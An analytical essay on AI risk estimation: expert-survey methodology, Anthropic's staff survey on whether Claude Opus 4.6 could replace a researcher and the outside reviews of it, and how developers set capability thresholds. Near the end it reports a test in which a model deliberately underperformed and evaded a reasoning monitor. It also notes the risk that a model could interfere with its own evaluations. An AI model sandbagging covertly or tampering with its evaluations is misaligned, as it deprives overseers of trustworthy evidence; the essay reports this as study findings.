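Asking for a percentage may push answers up. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When a different version of the question asked for odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The two versions also showed respondents different example probabilities, so the switch to odds may not explain the whole drop. Either way, most of these people evidently had no number in mind before they saw the question.

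No comparable experiment on AI experts seems to have been published. The effect may be smaller for machine learning researchers because they work with probabilities all the time. But the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also answered in percentages, and their median was 5%, the same as the public's. We won't know how many experts would turn their 5% into "1 in 20" and how many into "1 in 100,000" until somebody randomly assigns them to one format or the other.

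The same doubt applies to the Delphi study. An expert who divides 100 points among five boxes in whole numbers can't express a probability between zero and 1%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe from toxic content is barely possible has to either rule it out or give it at least 1%. This may partly explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Experts may also be prone to anchoring, which means staying close to a number they have just seen. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. That doesn't prove the list influenced anyone, and the experts' median ended up below 5%. Delphi panellists also see the group's earlier answers, which makes it hard to tell whether they are learning from those answers or anchoring on them.

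### Who gets asked and who answers

A survey's result also depends on whom the researchers invite (selection) and which of them don't reply (non-response). Selection was extreme in the non-profit Palisade Research's interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, some of whom put the chance of extinction at 10% or even 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says openly that they aren't representative. The Delphi study has a milder version of this problem. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

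AI Impacts avoids most of this by inviting everyone it can reach who published at six venues. Selection still matters because the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at those venues, so their staff are probably under-represented. Non-response is the greater concern. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and a response rate of 10%.

A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply are like those who don't. Suppose, though, that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. They made up 51% of respondents, so their true share would be

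(0.51 / 2) / (0.51 / 2 + 0.49) = 34%

and the true median would be below 10%. If they were half as likely to reply, their true share would be 68%. The response rate doesn't appear in the sum. A survey with 80% response could have the same bias in its replies, although there would then be far fewer missing people for it to matter to.

AI Impacts has several reasons, all from its 2023 survey, to think that nonresponse bias is small. The response rate was 15%, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and respondents were paid, so people didn't need an interest in extinction to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Women were less likely to reply and gave less extreme answers, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of the risk,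 so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate.

Some people refuse because they dislike the survey or disagree with its premises. A very small informal poll suggested that they might be as many as 10% of non-respondents, which AI Impacts thinks is too high. Even at 10%, they would be only 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median is the respondents' 45th-percentile answer, which AI Impacts says was still 5%.

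Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is AI Impacts' strongest evidence that people with a long-standing interest in the subject didn't produce the result. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everybody else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. AI Impacts calls the figures rough estimates but argues that they are still useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the survey seems good enough for that.

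Large surveys need this kind of checking too, but very small ones also have a large sampling error. In October 2026 Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40% of AI researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The figure came from a survey of 103 people, so even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of respondents preferred slower progress, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% preferred the current pace, so a journalist could truthfully report that a third of AI researchers want to slow down or that a third want to speed up.

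Readers can judge a survey only if its organisers publish the exact wording of every version of each question, the answer format, and any examples or earlier estimates that respondents saw. The organisers also need to say whom they invited, how they reached them, how many replied, and how many answered each question. They should report a mean alongside the median and the share of respondents who answered above and below a few round figures, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. Where a question combines several outcomes, such as extinction and disempowerment or a million deaths and $100 billion in damage, they should ask at least some respondents about each outcome separately.

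## Anthropic's staff survey on whether a model could replace a researcher

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Large surveys of AI experts mostly inform public debate, but Anthropic used this one directly in a safety decision. Outside reviewers later examined how Anthropic had run the survey.

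### The threshold and the saturated tests

Anthropic's safety policy at the time included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk would fall behind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 stresses that the bar is very high. Doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks isn't enough, because the job also requires weeks of work with little supervision.

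The company had previously used automated tests to show that its models were below the threshold. A model that fails at small research tasks can't do the whole job, so a low score is enough to show this. But a model that does well on them may still fail at longer projects, so a high score doesn't show whether it has reached the threshold.

By early 2026 most of the tests were saturated, meaning that Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them for the results to provide useful evidence. On one set of research tasks, a score under 0.6 would have ruled a model out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and the previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604. In another test, Opus 4.6 achieved a best speed-up of 427-fold on a piece of code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up.

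The 427-fold result came with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task. The best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold was 190-fold. A model's capabilities depend partly on its scaffold, so anyone asked whether it could replace a researcher "soon" has to guess how much scaffolds will improve.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard it already had in place and write a report arguing that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. It had already promised to write such reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The verdict on Opus 4.6 therefore changed little of what the company had to do next. But Anthropic soon also used the survey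 as its main evidence that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

The survey asked technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. The first answers were mixed:

| Answer | At first | After the follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
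| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Five participants, nearly a third of the total, gave answers that put the model at or near the threshold. Anthropic contacted each of them, and explains that several had given other answers that didn't fit. Some had said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, and others that it barely sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model.

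The check was reasonable, because someone who thinks that a model can replace a researcher but that it can't manage a week's work has probably misread one of the questions. Anthropic then reported in the system card that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, states, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

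The sentence was wrong about one of the five. METR, a testing organisation, reviewed the relevant part of the risk report and asked Anthropic about the follow-ups. Anthropic replied that one participant had never directly said that the threshold had not been met, though this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) describes this in its summary as counting a missing response as a negative one. It suggests that an accurate sentence would say that one participant didn't directly answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

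Summarising the table's first column as "none" lost more information than the one missing answer out of 16, which hardly changes the evidence. The system card gives the original split, but in a later section than the headline result, and the risk report gives only the final result. The system card is also not quite consistent, since it notes that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a researcher given sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

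### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the answer options as a more serious problem than the follow-ups. The lowest option was "unlikely within 3 months", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%, even though those estimates would justify very different precautions.

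The first answers can at least be turned into limits. If "likely" and "already possible" both mean 50% or more, then the average probability among the 16 was at least

(5 × 50% + 11 × 0%) / 16 = 16%

and it could have been as high as 66%. After the follow-ups, the average among the fifteen who answered was somewhere between zero and 50%. Neither range supports the words "very low".

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, makes a similar objection to the 50% line. To stay below a threshold, he argues, a company has to rule out that its model has crossed it, and someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a crossing hasn't ruled it out. He also doubts that the first model to cross the line would get many answers above 50%, because people would still be unsure about it. (He nevertheless thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6.)

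The survey's wording also pointed towards a particular answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards at stake, and its introduction described it to staff as one of the company's main inputs in ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks it plausible that this nudged people towards understating the model. Employees presumably also knew that a "yes" could make extra work for colleagues, although METR doesn't make that point.

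Anthropic followed up with only the five, which compounds the problem because it corrects mistakes in just one direction. Suppose that one person in five misreads the question, whichever way they answer. On average, one of the five worrying answers would then be a mistake, and so would about two of the eleven reassuring ones. Anthropic's procedure would catch the first mistake but miss the other two. One participant reported a productivity gain of 700%. If that person was among the eleven who answered "unlikely", Anthropic should have asked about that combination too.

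METR adds that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. Thezvi suspects the messages may have reminded people how important it was not to say yes. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, but found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It rates the follow-ups, the framing and the sample size as minor issues.

The sample was small. If 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, the true share of staff who would say yes could still have been about 17%, since a sample that size would have a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.83¹⁶ = 0.05). Anthropic got answers from 132 engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude, so a larger survey was feasible. But more answers wouldn't have helped much with the original options, because if a thousand people had ticked "under 50%", we still wouldn't know whether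 they meant 1% or 45%.

Based on these criticisms, METR recommends that Anthropic add an option such as "very unlikely (under 1%)", or let people write in any percentage. It also recommends that Anthropic use neutral wording, recruit more participants, and report how much access they had to the model and for how long. Finally, METR wants evidence that might give earlier warning than staff opinion, such as how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much it spends on different inputs to AI research.

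### From the survey to "very low" risk

In the risk report, Anthropic used the survey as the first step of a longer argument. If Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher, it can't automate all of AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field and treats automation there as an early sign of automation elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that the model can't automate research in weapons development, energy or any other key field either, and that the risk of a catastrophe by that route is very low.

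METR found gaps after each step. The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, a model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while humans only chose the direction. It would fail the test of replacing a researcher, because choosing a direction is part of the job. The second gap is the assumption that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is likely but says Anthropic needs to argue for it, for example by comparing models' performance with that of experts in several fields.

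The two documents also differ in tone. In the system card, Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as in a "gray zone". The risk report's summary describes the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The two statements are compatible, because automating an entire field is much harder than replacing one junior employee. But the survey was only about replacing a junior employee, and someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn how close Anthropic thought that judgement was.

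METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had measured the length of the programming tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, and by the spring people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared more information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report.

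This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's verdict was correct, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has a sound way of reaching such verdicts. The most persuasive evidence, months of public use, existed only because the company had already released the model. That kind of evidence would come too late for a model that was dangerous from its first day in use, and would never come for one that a company used only internally.

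### The terms of the review

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, after the release. A small team received non-public material, including the survey questions and a description of the follow-ups, and could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one about the risk report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The second version omits the complaint about the missing answer, and METR recommends reading the first.

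Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review. It made no redactions, and METR could have disclosed that fact if it had. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. METR says this was because the process is still a pilot, and it wants to remove the veto in future.

A reviewer who knows its review can be vetoed may soften its criticism in advance, even if the veto is never used. This is less worrying here because METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR also published a finding that Anthropic had misdescribed its most important piece of evidence, which a reviewer that was holding back would be unlikely to do. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the missing answer or the lowest option on the form.

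### How many people have to say yes

Even with better questions, someone has to decide how many worrying answers are too many. Anthropic had set a rule for its survey on Opus 4.5. The 18 participants came mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would consider the model below the threshold if fewer than half of them believed it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

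Opus 4.5 met both conditions. None of the 18 respondents thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it, with caveats, as a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median productivity gain was 100%, or a doubling. The mean was 220%, or a 3.2-fold boost, so using the mean would have reversed the result on productivity.

The first condition is surprisingly lax. If a quarter of the people who know a model best think it can do a junior colleague's job, that is a strong reason to suspect it can, but the result would count as reassuring under the rule.

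Some invented numbers show how lax it is. Suppose that if the model really had crossed the threshold, each participant would have a 40% chance of noticing and saying yes, and that if it hadn't, each would have a 5% chance of saying yes by mistake. Now suppose that 4 of the 18 say yes. This result is more likely if the model has crossed the threshold, by a ratio of

(0.40 / 0.05)⁴ × (0.60 / 0.95)¹⁴ = 6.6

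Someone who had put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 10% before the survey should now put it at 42%. Under Anthropic's rule, the same result would have counted towards ruling the threshold out. On these assumptions, a model that had crossed the threshold would get fewer than nine yes answers 74% of the time, and so satisfy the first condition.

The calculation assumes that the participants answer independently, but they are colleagues who talk to each other every day, so a real result of 4 out of 18 would mean less than the ratio of 6.6 suggests. On the same assumptions, a result of 0 out of 18 is strong evidence against a crossing, far stronger than Anthropic's rule required. The problem is with the other results that the company had said in advance it would accept.

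For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no rule beforehand, but wrote that it would expect a model above the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from staff in most or all areas of its research. The five original yes answers were 31% of the total, so they would have satisfied the first condition of the old rule without any follow-ups. On the numbers above, though, five out of 16 would have favoured a crossing by more than 200 to 1. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows why the conclusion depended so heavily on whether the five had really misunderstood.

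The two surveys also sampled different people. Anthropic had noticed that heavy users might work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate, so for Opus 4.6 it included staff from general research channels and people who maintain infrastructure. It acknowledges that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic describes the new productivity estimates as "more modest". The mean fell from 220% to 152%, but the median stayed at 100%. Because the mix of people changed, neither comparison shows whether the newer model helped more.

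### Whether people can judge how much AI helps them

METR also doubts that staff can answer such questions accurately, however well the company asks them. It bases this doubt on its own randomised trials, the best known of which it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, they expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

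In other words, on a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers took 119 minutes with it but thought they had taken 80. Even though they had just done the work themselves, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In early 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools, in which the raw results pointed to a speed-up. METR considered the new figures unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to take on tasks that they might have to do without AI. The finding relevant to Anthropic's survey is the gap between how much developers believed AI sped them up and the measured effect, and nothing in the follow-up shows that this gap has closed.

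The developers overestimated the AI. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, they will tend to think that a model is closer to replacing a colleague than it is, which makes their "no" more reassuring. But estimating how much time a tool saved you is a different task from predicting what a better scaffold would allow a model to do within three months. METR is especially sceptical of such predictions when people haven't spent much time with the model, and they could easily underestimate it instead.

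### The fourfold gain for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it did not release to the public, it focused on whether the model could speed up research as a whole rather than replace a researcher. The threshold was now a "dramatic acceleration", defined as AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have. Anthropic again surveyed its staff about productivity and reported a gain of about fourfold, which it said it took seriously and found consistent with its own experience. It still judged the model well short of the threshold, because doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

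Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company can tell what "fourfold" means. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, distinguishes several possible meanings:

- The help from AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, with no AI at all.
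- It is worth as much as having four times as many employees, again with no AI. This is worth much less, because extra people can't always speed up work that has to happen in sequence.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This may be worth less still, since people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who builds a chart in an hour instead of a week has sped up that job enormously, but if she would never have bothered without AI, the company has gained only a chart.

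Redwood Research thinks the first meaning is very unlikely to be true of Mythos Preview. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is about 1.55 times, and it believes well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. In METR's trial, people overestimated how much AI sped them up, which supports this scepticism.

If the fourfold figure were true in the first sense, Redwood Research would expect the complete automation of AI research much sooner than it does now. It explains why with a simple model. Progress in research depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments, so making people four times faster doesn't make research four times faster. Redwood Research estimates the effect of the labour alone as

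4^0.55 = 2.14

About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and a third from using more computing power to train models, which the employees' speed doesn't affect. The overall rate of progress would then be

(2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 = 1.76

times what it would be without AI, not far from Anthropic's line of 2. A gain in labour speed of about 5.3 times would reach the line. On the same model, Redwood Research's own guess of 1.55 implies progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

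The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, but 2.1 times as fast with 0.7, which is above the threshold. The same survey result could therefore support either verdict, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times larger is harder to defend. A 40-fold gain in labour speed would make progress more than five times as fast on Redwood Research's central estimate, and 2.3 times as fast even with the lowest exponent. Staff may have been giving a general impression rather than estimating anything in particular, in which case a survey result of 40 might well accompany a doubling of progress. Redwood Research would accept that explanation, but says Anthropic should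 then tell its readers so.

Redwood Research also disputes Anthropic's response to the possibility that help from AI had made Mythos Preview better than the usual trend would predict. Anthropic argued that any such help came from earlier models, so it would be little evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Redwood Research thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one should speed it up more.

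Redwood Research nonetheless considers surveys one of the best methods available, particularly for models that outsiders can't use. It wants Anthropic to publish the questions and how long people spent on them, and would like an outside organisation to run the interviews. METR recommends a larger sample, but Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of "productivity" and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they aren't representative. Redwood Research has the better argument because the question is so easy to misunderstand, as the five follow-ups on Opus 4.6 suggest. But people interested in AI forecasting may share the same assumptions, so the survey would need to report who the respondents were.

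### Judgements on later models

For Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall. If that is right, a verdict that Fable 5 can't automate research should also hold for Opus 5. With this approach, Anthropic doesn't have to start again with each release, but an error about one model would carry over to the next.

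According to Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude now produced a large majority of the code the company added to its own products and systems. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had saturated. "Not yet twice as fast" has the same weakness as "under 50%" on the staff survey, since it covers everything from a slight improvement to almost double the speed.

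Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", whereas the overview in its February report had rated it "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction. The rating can be read as either raised or unchanged, because the February report also used "low" in its explanation. Anthropic attached no number to either phrase, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its estimate of the risk had gone up or only its uncertainty.

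The August report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says the Trust had not done so for this one and thinks it should next time.

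## Safety thresholds and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Developers also set capability thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. As models have improved, developers have found it harder to show whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. When unsure, they have sometimes added the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra, released in September 2026, had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety policy. It found that the model hadn't crossed the lower "High" threshold for speeding up AI research. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might yet change this conclusion.

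### Which mistake each verdict guards against

A company needs positive evidence of a dangerous ability to say that a model has crossed a threshold. This requirement prevents false alarms, which cost money, delay research and get in the way of legitimate users. But if only such evidence could trigger safeguards, the company would release a model without safeguards whenever it was unsure whether the model had the ability.

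Saying that a model has "not crossed" a threshold may mean only that nobody has proved it dangerous, which leaves the burden of proof on those who worry about it. It may also mean that the company has ruled out the dangerous ability, which is a much stronger claim and puts the burden on the company. Treating doubtful models as having crossed the threshold puts the burden on the company too. This guards against releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also means applying safeguards to some models that don't need them.

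Suppose a company has ten models, each with a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold, and no test can tell them apart. If the company treats them all as having crossed it, about nine sets of safeguards will be unnecessary. If it waits for proof, it will release about one dangerous model without safeguards. If a missed danger does a hundred times as much harm as a set of safeguards, the cutoff under Palmer and Richardson's rule is 1%, so the company shouldn't claim to have ruled out a danger whose probability is higher than 1%.

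OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the High and Critical thresholds, doesn't say how unlikely a threshold crossing must be before the company can dismiss it. It asks for a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, objects that a policy so vague about the level of assurance isn't much of a commitment.

Under the framework, an internal committee reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. Staff are also supposed to start work on safeguards once a crossing looks likely. The committee's listed options don't include treating a model as having crossed the threshold while the question is still open, but this has become OpenAI's standard approach in biology.

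### Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons

Anthropic faced the problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company had to decide whether the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required the third level, ASL-3.

One team at Anthropic tested the model and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and outside experts were consulted. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. For each test, the report used the best score that any version of the model had achieved during training, including versions without safety training. This was cautious because different versions did best on different tests, so the combined scores may overstate how capable any single version was.

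Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor on the weapons-related tests, and its behaviour worried the experts who probed it for dangerous help. Several outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it wrote that it could not "clearly rule out" the risk and adopted ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". In the same document, it ruled out a need for ASL-4 and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at ASL-2.

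By November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, the doubt also applied to the next threshold, CBRN-4. Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it. Opus 4.5 scored close to or above the cutoffs once used to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and parts of the threshold were hard to measure.

Anthropic repeated that passage in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, and concluded that the new model had not crossed CBRN-4. Its main evidence was a trial in which experts worked with the model. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to them than Opus 4.5 had been, and their plans contained slightly more errors serious enough to make a plan fail.

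The comparison with Opus 4.5 is weak support for the verdict, because Anthropic had been unsure about Opus 4.5 too. The critical errors are better evidence, but they are reassuring only if the people using the model couldn't find and correct them. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be, which abilities they would need and how those abilities translate into real risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Running the same trial with more experts would not improve that understanding.

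Anthropic ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, but described this conclusion as "less clear" than it would like, with a "substantial degree of uncertainty". In May 2025, similar doubts had led it to treat an earlier model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have been more confident the second time, or it may have applied a looser standard, perhaps because the next level of safeguards would be more burdensome. It published no probability for either decision, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

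Anthropic had avoided the problem for automated research by promising a risk report whatever the verdict. A company can do this when the duty takes little effort, but it is harder when the duty is, for example, to secure a model against sophisticated thieves.

The policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks against which Anthropic could judge Opus 4.6. Yet the model had achieved near-perfect results on one hacking benchmark and, according to Anthropic, had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests. It had also shown signs of abilities that Anthropic had expected only later. Anthropic said it would invest in harder tests and better monitoring, although no rule required this.

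Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to test Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this had created a significant risk, because it had found no sign that the model was pursuing dangerous goals. But a later model that did have such goals could interfere with the evidence used to assess it.

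### The February 2026 rewrite

Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more to regular reports on the overall level of risk. The decisions on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show why a company might want this, since the tests no longer settled whether a model had crossed the threshold. A risk report can describe that uncertainty and also cover safeguards, which a verdict about capability leaves out.

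Critics say the new policy removed a tripwire. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold required particular safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional version of that promise in the new policy. If each model is a little riskier than the last, every increase can be judged acceptable in a series of reports, and the company may never have to stop.

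The rewrite still has thresholds. It sets two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest models had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before.

That admission is candid, but like the company's ratings of "low" and "very low" risk, it doesn't include a number. Anthropic's confidence that its models could not help people make new kinds of weapon might have fallen from 99% to 95%, or from 80% to 55%. In the second case, the company would have thought it almost as likely as not that they could.

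### OpenAI's precautionary "High" in biology

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A High model needs strong safeguards before release.

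In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

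*Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends the decision as an example to other developers because OpenAI acted before it had proof. OpenAI later used almost the same sentence for GPT-5.

More than a year later, the classification of Astra was still precautionary. OpenAI based it partly on four tests of whether the model knows how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. For each, it had set a level of performance that would suggest the model was High:

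| Test | Level suggesting High | Astra's raw score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so the raw score can make a model look less capable than it is. The last column gives an upper bound by counting every refused question as correct. On the test of unwritten knowledge, the treatment of refusals determines whether Astra scores above the line. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra answered about 38 correctly and refused about 16. On the roughly 44 it didn't refuse, its accuracy was about 86%, which is also above the line. The result therefore doesn't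 depend on assuming that Astra would have got every refused question right, although the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

Three of the tests set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of human experts. The test on unpublished procedures had only 12 experts, so its threshold depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best scores. A different group of volunteers could easily have moved it by several points. This matters little for Astra, which was well above the threshold on either score, but it could matter for a model close to it.

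Astra was above the line on three of the four tests when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated and is considering retiring them. It could learn more from laboratory studies, but the novice trial was too small to settle the question even for 2025 models.

Caution also accumulates across stages. OpenAI takes the upper bound of the score, then treats the model as High even though the evidence isn't conclusive. Each step is defensible, but someone who sees only the word "High" may add a further margin of caution, like the adviser and official described earlier.

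### Experts who set the line before the test

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes helping an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. To assess whether Astra reached it, OpenAI relied on four tests of whether the model could predict the results of biology experiments. For three of the tests, OpenAI first decided what score would be worrying, drawing on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests, scoring 0.40 on one where the line was 0.60 and 0.45 on another where it was 0.75. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical.

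Fixing the threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away an alarming score, and the framework requires this for its automated tests. But OpenAI says that setting thresholds is difficult and that its approach is preliminary, and it expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. It also gives a single number for each threshold and doesn't report how much the experts disagreed. Suppose seven of the 14 experts had said scores become worrying at 0.35 and the other seven had said 0.85. The average would be 0.60, and Astra's 0.40 would fall below the threshold even though half the experts would have found it worrying.

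A low score is also evidence of inability only if the model was trying. OpenAI tested whether Astra could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them.

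OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model. This isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged in the biology tests, because in the experiment it was following instructions. But it weakens every verdict of "not crossed" that rests on a low score. Verdicts of "crossed" are unaffected, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

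A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet specified any, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

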